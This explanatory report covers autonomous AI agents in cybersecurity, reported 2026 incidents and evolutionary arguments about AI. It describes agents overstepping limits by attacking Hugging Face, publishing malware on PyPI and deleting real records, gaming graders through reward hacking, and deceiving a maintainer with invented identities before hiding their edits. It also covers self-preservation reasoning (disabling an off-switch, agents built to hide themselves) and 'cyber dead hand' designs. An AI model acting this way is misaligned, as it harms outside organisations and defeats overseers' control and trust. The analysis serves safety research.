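PayPal's practice is better evidence than any of the predictions, but the company limits it to cases in which it is confident of the right response. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief also argues for removing people only from certain decisions, such as how to respond to a capable attacker. For those decisions, the article says, a reviewer who redoes the agent's work loses most of the time the agent saved, and one who merely clicks "approve" adds little protection.

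### Responses that people approve in advance

A company can avoid much of this dilemma by deciding how to respond before an attack. It might program its network to disconnect any laptop that starts encrypting hundreds of files a minute, then alert an analyst. Nobody can step in during the 10 seconds this takes, so the response is unsupervised. But people chose the trigger and the action, and the analyst can reconnect the laptop half an hour later if it was a false alarm.

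This response is automatic but not self-directed. The software only needs to keep the attack from spreading until a person has had time to think. It does not need to identify the attacker or plan a counter-attack. The response-time model shows that the first move must be fast, but not that every later move must be.

Automatic responses also have drawbacks. Suppose a company gets 10,000 alerts a day and its software wrongly shuts down a machine in response to 0.1 percent of them, or 10 a day. If five other alerts are real attacks and the software correctly shuts down a machine for each, two-thirds of its shutdowns are mistakes.

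Whether this is worthwhile depends on how fast the attacks are. If they take five minutes on average, the software stops almost five attacks a day that the analyst would have missed, so it is worthwhile if a wrongful shutdown does less than about half as much harm as a successful attack. If attacks take an hour, the analyst would have stopped three of the five anyway, so a wrongful shutdown must do less than about a fifth as much harm. Disconnecting a laptop will usually meet either condition, but shutting down a hospital's patient monitors might not.

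At RSAC, Randall Degges of the vendor Snyk suggested that companies record an agent's decisions, check how often a person would have made the same ones, and remove the person as the figure approaches 100 percent. An agent that agreed with people 99.9 percent of the time would do very well on this test but could still cause those 10 shutdowns a day. Companies also need to know how much damage each mistake would do.

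Attackers can also turn a defensive agent against its owner. An agent that can delete files and close accounts on every machine is a valuable target. According to Kutscher, Mandiant has already seen malware that looks for AI tools on a victim's computer and uses them to search for configuration files. Attackers might not need to hijack the agent, since they could fake the signs of an attack and let it shut down the company's own machines. Both dangers are reasons to limit the agent's powers, because an agent that can only disconnect laptops cannot delete backups, even if an attacker controls it.

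### Slowing the attack down

Defenders can also slow attacks down. Network segmentation divides a network into parts with strict controls between them, so an intruder who gets into the sales department's computers still has to break into the payment system. If segmentation increased the average length of an attack from five minutes to two hours, an analyst with a 30-minute delay would stop 78 percent of attacks instead of 0.25 percent.

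Patching prevents some attacks from starting, and AI can help with that too. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security), security experts Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron describe a 2025 competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency. Seven teams' systems found 54 flaws in four hours of computing time. The three experts imagine networks that eventually find and repair their own flaws, although they call this speculation. They also fear that attackers could gain capabilities too fast for anyone to handle.

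Self-repairing networks would need less human supervision. A faulty patch can break the program it is meant to protect, and a company that waits for a person to test each patch loses some of the speed of automatic repair. But a company can usually test patches before an attack, when it has hours or days. Dubber and Lazar point out that experts have also recommended network segmentation for years, yet many organisations have not done it because it is expensive and complicated or because they trust their existing defences too much.

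### When attackers learn the rules

Attackers can study a fixed rule and find a way round it. If the network disconnects laptops that encrypt hundreds of files a minute, an attacker can encrypt the files more slowly. AI makes this much easier. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software. If a product detected it, the agents rewrote the software and tested it again, until no product did. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get round such defences faster than defenders can develop them.

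This is a strong reason to want defensive agents that can recognise unfamiliar attacks, but a weaker reason to let them choose their own goals. A company can give an agent great freedom to decide what looks suspicious and very little in how it responds. The agent might learn new signs of an intrusion every hour and still be allowed only to disconnect a machine, suspend an account, or call an analyst.

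Attackers would then adapt to the permitted actions, perhaps by hiding on machines that the agent may not disconnect. Defenders would feel pressure to add a fourth and fifth action, but people can make those decisions between attacks, without a 10-second deadline. The pressure for self-direction therefore still exists, but it is slower and comes more from the variety of attacks than from their speed.

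Permissions also help only if agents keep to them. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Agents that cannot ask for orders

A second reason to remove supervision is that a machine may be unable to contact a human, which would matter even if attacks were slow. A drone in flight cannot reach an analyst while the enemy is jamming its radio, and it cannot disconnect its navigation computer and wait, because the computer has to keep working.

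Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory has developed this argument in the most detail. He took part in a 2016–2020 NATO research project on software agents to defend military vehicles, ships and drones. Theron, Kott and colleagues argue in *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (2018) that human security staff cannot easily reach such systems or react fast enough. The enemy may jam communications, or the crew may keep radio silence to avoid detection. A tank crew is also unlikely to include a malware expert.

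Even a working radio link may be untrustworthy. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, explains that sophisticated malicious software may cut or fake a vehicle's communications with its monitoring centre early in an attack. The vehicle might then appear healthy to staff there while the attack continues. Kott expects the same problem in self-driving cars and other machines that work with little human involvement.

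He also thinks that even if people could intervene during an attack, they would often do harm. He compares them to a passenger who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car when a pedestrian steps into the road. The passenger probably monitors the road less closely than the car does and is out of practice at driving. A person fighting malicious software is in an even worse position, because roads are designed for human drivers, while events in a computer are too fast and numerous for anyone to follow.

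The comparison is convincing only if the agent is already better than a person, which Kott largely assumes. It also applies only to the few seconds in which someone might intervene. Kott still wants people to set the agent's goals, choose its training data and test it before use. Once it was in use, they could change its goals and limits without taking it offline, as long as they could contact it.

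*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) sets limits on the defense agent it describes. The agent may take destructive actions, such as deleting software, only on its own computer and only under rules of engagement. A remote controller must be able to watch, direct and change it whenever communications allow. The agent may copy itself to another friendly machine only in exceptional cases of military necessity that people have specified beforehand.

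In their example of an attack, the agents take only modest actions, all of which a person could have approved in advance. Infected maintenance equipment puts malicious software on a military vehicle. One agent detects the software probing the vehicle's network and warns the others. A second finds an unauthorised change to a file, and a third makes the radio refuse any changes without special permission. The agents then isolate their systems, and the maintenance team finds the malicious software.

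Other parts of the design give the agent more independence. It must learn from experience and make plans that an enemy would not expect. It must also hide and protect itself, because malicious software will try to destroy it first. Kott's description of the architecture also includes a component for modifying the agent's goals. The designers chose self-preservation as a goal, so pursuing it does not make the agent self-directed. But if the agent malfunctioned, its ability to hide could make it harder for its owner to find and remove.

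In their 2018 design, Kott and colleagues acknowledged that an agent might break the computer it is defending, and argued that its users must weigh this risk against the death or destruction the enemy could cause. Accepting the risk is reasonable on a battlefield, but few offices face the same choice. They also wrote that, as far as they knew, no agent with all these abilities existed. By 2023 Kott could cite a prototype that responded to an attack with a defensive action, but that is far from an army relying on such agents in combat.

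### Military attack agents and the "cyber dead hand"

An attacking agent may be just as isolated, because any message it sends to its operators from inside an enemy network could reveal it. Dubber and Lazar call the development of such military agents inevitable, arguing that states will soon be able to build them and have strong reasons to do so.

They argue that such agents are feasible by going through the seven stages of a standard model of cyberattacks, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's aim. They conclude that AI tools could already do every stage except the last alone or nearly alone. In the last stage, the agent has to decide what to do with its access. The remaining work is mostly combining the tools into a reliable system. The GTG-1002 campaign fits this description fairly well, since the agents did most of the work and people made the final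 decisions.

Dubber and Lazar give two reasons why states would want autonomous AI agents. A state could use them to coerce another country by threatening its electricity, fuel or water. It could also use them to build a "cyber dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the state's leadership or cuts it off from the internet. The term comes from plans to automate nuclear retaliation. Dubber and Lazar think a dead hand would appeal especially to smaller countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. They also think competition would lead states to deploy agents before fully testing them.

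A dead hand must by definition act without orders, and it might also need a lot of freedom. A missile can wait in its silo for years, but an agent that depends on a flaw in a power company's software becomes useless when the company fixes the flaw. To remain a threat, the agent would have to keep finding new ways in. It would also have to survive attempts to remove it, so its owner would want the persistence that a business has no reason to pay for.

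In Dubber and Lazar's example of an attack on an election, the agent decides more for itself than any agent in Kott's work. A government tells it only to disrupt another country's elections. The agent picks the electoral commission as its target, reads stolen documents to learn when officials print the voter lists, and decides to wipe the data the day before, without anyone approving the target or the date.

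States have reasons to keep humans supervising these agents. An agent that picks the wrong target could start a war, and one that mistakes a broken cable for an enemy attack could retaliate against a country that did nothing. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that nuclear-armed states have said they prefer to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. But they argue that restraint is less likely with cyber weapons, which are cheaper and easier to deny, and that states could not easily verify a ban.

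They also consider the objection that AI agents are too unreliable to work alone. They answer that networks are easier to understand than the physical world because computers exchange clearly labelled messages according to fixed rules. This is a good answer to the worry that an agent might misread its surroundings, as a robot might mistake a shadow for a wall, but it does not address the problem GTG-1002 had when Claude reported successes that had not happened. An agent with nobody to check its claims could easily base the rest of its actions on a password that never worked.

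The case for inevitability therefore rests on strong motives and on technology that is nearly good enough. These make it very likely that some states will try to build such agents, but they are weaker evidence that states will let the agents choose targets without approval. A state can often get most of the benefit of autonomy while leaving a few decisions to humans, as GTG-1002 did. The dead hand is an exception because it has to work when nobody is left to make those decisions.

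Dubber and Lazar propose three groups of remedies. To keep the agents from spreading, states should protect them from leaks and never give them to proxy groups, and researchers should think carefully before publishing models or code that could help build one. To fight an agent that has escaped control, defenders need software that recognises unusual behaviour, decoy systems where they can lure and study the agent, and ways to feed it corrupted data. To limit the damage, operators of critical infrastructure should divide up their networks, keep paper or other offline records, and make sure people can still run the equipment by hand.

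Some of these defensive tools would themselves have to act faster than a person can, but the measures that limit damage give people more time. A water company that can run its pumps by hand can wait for an engineer, even if the attack on its computers took only five minutes.

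## How agents come to act beyond their instructions

Businesses and network defenders have strong reasons to want AI agents that work without supervision, but few to want agents that choose their own goals. Self-directed agents can still appear by accident. An agent may work out that a step nobody mentioned would help it do its task, or it may have learned in training that such steps work. In 2026, agents built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations during tests, although nobody had told them to.

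### Omohundro's four drives

Omohundro argued that designers will want systems that act approximately rationally. A rational system chooses the action it expects to advance its goal the most. He argued that such systems have drives to protect themselves, acquire resources, replicate and be efficient, because these help with almost any goal.

Suppose a library uses an agent to correct records in a large catalogue, and the agent's only goal is to correct as many as possible by morning. It can correct 10,000 in a night, but there is a 20 percent chance that the caretaker will switch it off halfway through. If it just does the work, it can expect to correct 0.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 5,000 = 9,000 records. If it first disables the switch, which takes as long as correcting 100 records, it will correct 9,900. Disabling the switch is therefore the better plan for reaching its goal, even though nobody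 told the agent to keep itself running.

The other drives follow in the same way. If the agent took over a second computer and ran a copy of itself there, it could correct almost twice as many records, and the copy would keep working if the caretaker switched off the original. If it used less computing power for each record, it could correct more of them on the same machine.

This reasoning makes several assumptions. The agent's goal must count only corrected records. If the goal also deducted the equivalent of 1,000 records for interfering with the switch, the agent would expect to score 8,900 by interfering, and would leave the switch alone. The agent must also know about the switch and be able to disable it. Finally, it must expect to get away with interfering. If the library discards the night's work whenever it catches the agent doing so, a 10 percent chance of getting caught is enough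 to make honest work the better plan.

But that deterrent fails if the agent cannot do its task honestly, perhaps because someone has locked the catalogue. Cheating is then the better plan even with a 99 percent chance of getting caught, unless getting caught is worse than failing.

### How training rewards overstepping

Developers train today's AI models by having them attempt a huge number of tasks and reinforcing whatever behaviour scores well, rather than by writing in a single goal. A model can therefore learn to overstep its instructions without calculating the benefit, if doing so scored well in training.

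OpenAI found examples of this when it investigated why its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got into the place where OpenAI kept the original and copied it. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took full control of its machine and changed the time directly. Both agents scored well, so training made similar behaviour more likely.

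Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a model earns its reward without doing the task as its designers intended. OpenAI found that cheating and probing became more common during training that contributed to the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had also trained this model to be highly persistent. The model rarely gave up, so it may have been more likely to try dishonest methods when honest ones failed. OpenAI adds that developers often want agents to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise.

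If bad training tasks are the only reason agents overstep their instructions, developers can mostly solve the problem by finding and fixing those tasks. But if Omohundro is right, a model trained on flawless tasks could still overstep whenever its goal left out something people care about.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the instructions told the agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would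 fail. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has solved 198 of them, or 22 percent, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved. This fits the reasoning about agents that cannot succeed honestly, but the agents probably also worked longer on the unsolved tasks, which gave them more time to find one another.

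They got in touch through a store of software packages that OpenAI let them all use. On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a note in the store asking for ideas. Others replied. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents eventually used the store as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They set up mailboxes, assigned each other work and developed rules for vetoing risky actions. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

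The agents also found a way onto the internet, where they came across login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. About 700 agents then attacked the company. They ran commands on its servers and downloaded private data, including four code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

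OpenAI had missed a chance to step in earlier. On 27 June, a security alert led its staff to an earlier group of agents using the same store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents were unsupervised during the attack because nobody at OpenAI knew about it in time to intervene.

### Why the agents joined

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked so that they could fool it, while OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the solutions to the tasks. Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grader to check their logs to see whether they had used the intended flaw. As METR understands it, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

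METR had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting access to the grader or information about it, 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' logs, and 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. These categories overlap, so OpenAI's account is at least partly right. The 66 most closely match Omohundro's drive to acquire resources, since METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. However, METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which made them, was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

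The agents often acknowledged that they were overstepping. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

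### Agents that did not outlast their budgets

Some of these agents put themselves at risk, although Omohundro's argument predicts that agents will protect themselves. Each agent had a budget that limited how much work it could do. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that could crash them or ruin their chances of passing, so that others could learn from the results. One agent told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would "accept permadeath".

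Some of this is consistent with the argument. A rational agent protects itself only because that helps it achieve its goal, and several volunteers thought they had already failed. But an agent that cared only about its own task would gain nothing by helping others with theirs. OpenAI's more likely explanation is that it had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and they carried the habit over to unapproved channels.

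The agents tried harder to preserve their work than to preserve themselves. The one that started the message board passed its notes to another agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget.

None of the agents became self-sustaining. They ran commands on other people's machines but still depended on OpenAI to run the model. Neither OpenAI nor METR describes an agent that paid for its own computing power or kept going after its run ended. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process had ended their runs. All 11 of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by then or stopped soon afterwards, and activity fell sharply before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack.

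Shutting down the earlier agents did not remove everything they had left behind. On 19 July, agents built on a different OpenAI model found keys and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the software store.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic has reported four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cyber tests. The agents worked alone, and each had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, which was false because of a configuration error, and they were not told which systems were off limits.

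In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data and deleted records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it could not abort its task. An internal research model also broke into outside systems, but stopped when it realised they were real. It may have stopped by luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident.

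Anthropic is most concerned about an incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The agent decided to publish malicious software on PyPI, a public library of Python programs, and wait for its fictional target to install it. Publishing required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. The agent looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment credentials to buy a phone number, then found a free email service that worked. Fifteen real systems installed the software, and the agent used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new software. PyPI removed the program within an hour.

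Each of these steps was a subgoal that nobody had approved. This was the closest any of the agents came to covering its own costs, but the money was meant for a phone number, not for keeping the agent running.

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by Claude, because Claude had regularly described the internet as a simulation. It has since changed its mind. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the agent had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic concludes that the agent's reasoning was biased toward continuing. This is also a reason to be cautious about METR's findings on motive, because they rely heavily on what agents wrote in their reasoning.

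The agent may have continued partly because it had already started. Anthropic replayed the incident from points near the harmful actions and added a reminder to stay within the task. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. Omohundro's rational agent would not behave this way, since three turns of work do not make an instruction less relevant. The result also suggests that a rule an agent reads at the start of a ten-hour task may do little to restrain it by the end.

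Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. But only about 2 percent of them contained enough signs of internet access to need a closer look, so the search provides little evidence of how often agents misbehave when they can reach real systems.

### The AISI test

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. It says in its *Incident Report* that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled. It found 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of 122 runs, that took place between 25 and 28 July 2026, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). AISI tested seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

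In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes AISI's description. The agent researched the project's maintainers, then invented several identities and used them to try to persuade a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent real people messages, some containing harmful files. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

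Accounts differ on what AISI had told the agents. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI had not explicitly said what they must not do on the internet. But according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, OpenAI said that its model's two actions used the internet in ways the instructions prohibited. Unclear instructions might excuse visiting the wrong website, but they don't explain well why an agent would invent people to deceive a stranger.

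### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Headlines often say these agents have gone "rogue", which Techdirt calls an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, similarly believed that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was cautiously mapping out what it could do (Fortune, 2026).

The word can also distract from human error. OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic's agents could reach real companies only because of a configuration error. AISI admitted that its design choices had partly enabled its agents' behaviour, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

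Those mistakes gave the agents access, but they don't explain what the agents did with it. AISI's agents had internet access by design, yet 112 of the 122 runs involved no unsanctioned action, and five of the seven models took none. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face attack was as much a failure of alignment (the models did not behave as their developers intended) as of security.

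The agents' choices have human causes too, since people designed the training that rewarded cheating. Developers can also influence those choices through the software and instructions they provide to customers. In early experiments, OpenAI found that using its own could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. Customers can change those instructions, though, and Anthropic warns that behaviour in simulations may not predict behaviour in the real world.

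The problem extends beyond a few badly run tests. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Some of the human errors behind them are also much harder to find than an open internet connection. OpenAI took two days in early July to block the flaw that had given agents administrator access to its software store, but it discovered some of the ways its training had rewarded cheating only after the attack on Hugging Face.

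## How natural selection could act on AI systems

The agents that attacked Hugging Face overstepped their instructions at least partly because of how OpenAI had trained them. Natural selection could also make such behaviour common. If agents that overstep their instructions leave more copies than agents that don't, their share of the population grows, even if no developer rewards the behaviour and no agent is trying to spread.

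### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known account of what natural selection requires. He stated three conditions, without reference to genes: individuals in a population differ from each other (variation), some kinds survive and reproduce more than others (differential fitness), and parents that reproduce more tend to have offspring that reproduce more (inheritance).

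Suppose a company runs 1,000 customer-service agents on one AI model, each with a slightly different prompt (its written instructions). Every week the company deletes the 100 agents that closed the fewest complaints and replaces them with copies of the 100 that closed the most. The prompts vary, the copies keep the same text, and some prompts are copied more than others, so all three conditions for natural selection hold. If one prompt leads agents to discourage refund requests, and they close more complaints as a result, that prompt will spread even though nobody at the company chose to discourage refunds.

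Hendrycks argues that AI systems in general meet the three conditions for natural selection. Users adapt them to different jobs, companies build new versions from old ones or imitate rivals, and people adopt some systems more than others. But he says car designs, legal systems and musical genres also meet these conditions, so a population can meet them without being dangerous.

### What counts as an individual, and as a copy

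An agent has at least three parts that people or programs can copy: the model's weights, the prompt, and the surrounding software that provides its tools and memory. Philosophers of biology distinguish the thing that gets copied from the thing whose success determines how often that copying happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* calls the second an "interactor", which meets its environment "as a cohesive whole". In the customer-service example, the competing agents are the interactors, but only their prompts evolve. The company could keep using those prompts even if it switched to a different model.

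Anyone can change a prompt in seconds, but changing a model's weights usually takes further training. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) points out that copying a weight file reproduces it exactly, so a model that reproduces only in this way cannot evolve. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) likewise argues that modern AI systems do not naturally have heritable variation. Selection could still act on differences that already exist. If 100 different open-weight models all made perfect copies of themselves, the fastest-spreading one would gradually displace the others. Evolution would then stop because no other variants would be left.

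*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats whole families of models as the individuals. It counts a new model as a descendant of an older one if it inherits a substantial part of the older model's weights, design, training method or data. It defines fitness as performance on a range of benchmarks, so selection favours models that do well on tests.

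Hintze counts a copy as offspring only if it can reproduce in turn. A company may run a popular model in a million separate sessions a day, but a session that ends with the customer's conversation has no descendants.

### How fast a variant spreads

Suppose a variant makes up 1 percent of a population and leaves 10 percent more copies than its rivals in every generation. Its odds, the number of copies of the variant divided by the number of all the others, start at 1/99. They grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so the variant reaches half the population when:

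1.1ⁿ = 99, or n = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48 generations

Another 48 generations take it to 99 percent. If it starts as one in a million, it needs about 145 generations to reach half.

People can reverse this spread with a fairly small penalty. If they find and delete enough copies to cut the variant's fitness by 10 percent, its odds change by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 each generation. The variant then dies out slowly, and still makes up about 0.37 percent of the population after 100 generations. The penalty must exceed 9.1 percent, or the variant keeps spreading. If people intend a 10 percent penalty but recognise only half the copies, the factor is 1.045, and the variant reaches half the population in about 104 generations.

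The calculation leaves out luck, which matters most when a variant is new. If each copy makes an average of 1.1 copies, with the number following a Poisson distribution, a variant that starts as a single copy has only about an 18 percent chance of founding a lasting lineage. Most slightly advantageous variants therefore disappear before anyone notices them.

### The Price equation

These calculations assume that every copy keeps the trait that made its parent successful. The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, drops that assumption. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a version that can be written as:

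Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ sᵢ(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

Here z measures a trait, f is fitness, and a bar means the average over the population. The left side is the change in the average trait over one generation. The first term on the right is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers changes made in copying. In it, sᵢ is the share of new copies that come from variant i, and zᵢ′ is the average trait among those copies. When the first term is positive, the trait becomes more common unless copying removes it faster than selection spreads it.

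For the variant that starts at 1 percent, selection raises the share of agents with the trait by about 0.099 percentage points in the first generation. If developers retrain each new copy, and this removes the trait from 10 percent of the copies that inherit it, retraining lowers the share by about 0.110 points, so the trait becomes rarer despite its advantage. If retraining removes the trait from half of those copies, a rare variant has to leave more than twice as many copies as its rivals to spread.

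Lewontin's conditions are therefore not quite enough. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes his 1985 claim that any trait meeting them "may be expected to evolve", but this trait varies, is partly inherited and raises fitness, and still declines. Hendrycks gives a stricter list, based on new formulations in Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). It requires that copying not be biased against the trait, and that the trait itself help cause the extra copies. Without that last requirement, if a model spread because its maker owned the most data centres, all its other traits, including its writing style, would seem to have caused its success.

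Hendrycks uses the Price equation to show that natural selection does not depend on biology. He is right, but the equation applies to helpful and harmful traits alike, so we cannot use it to predict whether agents that deceive people or resist being switched off will leave more copies.

### Hendrycks's argument

To argue from the general theory to a danger, Hendrycks needs two claims, that natural selection "may be a dominant force in AI development" and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means behaviour that increases an agent's own spread, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no malice or even awareness. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males. The mothers are then ready to mate sooner, so genes for this behaviour spread.

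In Hendrycks's account, competition drives selection. As companies stop checking their agents' work, they also give them vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire people. Some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of agent has more options, so Hendrycks expects it to perform better and rivals to copy it.

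He expects selection to favour self-preservation too. If one agent is easy to switch off and another is so tightly connected to a firm's daily work that removing it would be disruptive, the second is more likely to still be running next year. Agents like the second make supervision harder, so people have less influence over which agents spread next.

War could push people to take risks knowingly. Hendrycks imagines leaders who expect a 10 percent chance of losing control if they give their AI weapons more autonomy, but are certain to lose the war if they don't. They might reasonably accept the 10 percent risk.

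His historical evidence is that developers have already traded safety for performance. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion with explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself. It could have beaten Deep Blue easily and could also learn other games, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Developers gave up some transparency, but AlphaZero was no harder to switch off than Deep Blue. The example therefore supports the claim that competition erodes safety measures much better than it supports the claim that selection favours selfishness.

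The example of the two legal rules also works only if the agent judges well when to use its extra options, because an agent that gets its owner fined will probably leave fewer copies. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how often people catch the agent, as in the calculation where a harmful variant spread because people recognised only half the copies. Hendrycks similarly warns that people will copy agents that use harmful methods as long as nobody detects them.

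Hendrycks writes in his conclusion, "Perhaps altruistic AIs will be the fittest", and adds that humans might always control which AIs are fittest, but he considers both possibilities "by default, unlikely". He calls high selection pressure "plausible" and says its intensity depends on how fast AI systems adapt, how varied they are and how strongly people compete. In his view, the three conditions guarantee some selection, and only its intensity is uncertain. But the direction of selection is also uncertain, and intense pressure to be useful would produce very useful agents.

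### Why altruism might not protect humans

Natural selection has also produced a great deal of cooperation. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their group, and worker ants serve their colony without having offspring of their own. Hendrycks reviews the main mechanisms proposed to explain such behaviour and argues that they would help AI systems cooperate with each other but not with people.

Kin selection explains altruism between relatives. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if:

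relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so natural selection favors helping a sibling only when the benefit to the sibling is more than twice the cost to the helper. Two agents with identical weights would have a relatedness of 1 and should help each other whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Humans share no weights with either agent. Hendrycks says that humans are more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that we would not want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows.

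But the same rule gives agents from different developers little reason to help one another, so kin selection would not unite AI systems against humanity. Hendrycks acknowledges in an appendix that it may make more evolutionary sense for agents with dissimilar information to compete.

Reciprocity works between unrelated individuals because each helps expecting something in return. Hendrycks thinks this will protect people only while they have something to offer. Humans rarely cooperate with ravens, he writes, and AI systems far more capable than us might see as little point in cooperating with us. But people would still have something to offer as long as they own the computers and power stations, because agents would need their goodwill to keep running. Reciprocity would fail only once agents could obtain computers and power without us.

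Groups whose members cooperate can also outcompete groups whose members don't. Hendrycks replies that a group of only AI systems would outcompete a mixed group of AI systems and humans unless the humans added something, and that cooperation within groups often goes with hostility between groups. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop and attack outsiders.

All these mechanisms explain how altruism can arise when nobody designs it, but developers can train a model to be helpful directly. In terms of the Price equation, they can restore helpfulness in every new version through the second term. Hendrycks answers that other developers will build less altruistic agents, which will outcompete the helpful ones. His argument therefore depends less on kinship or reciprocity than on whether helpful agents spread more slowly.

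### Evolution experiments with software

Evolution in software can produce exploitation that nobody planned. In Tierra, a system that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, short programs copied themselves in a computer's memory, with occasional random changes. Parasites soon appeared that had lost the instructions for copying themselves and used their neighbours' instead. They were shorter, so they took less time to copy. Ray had not written a parasite or rewarded programs for becoming one.

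Hintze tested whether language models could evolve too. Each "organism" was a tiny language model that had learned to recite one text, its genome. The genome was also a program that, when run by Hintze's software, trained a new model to recite the same text. Any mistakes the new model made became mutations in the next generation. An AI coding agent wrote the genomes and ran the experiments.

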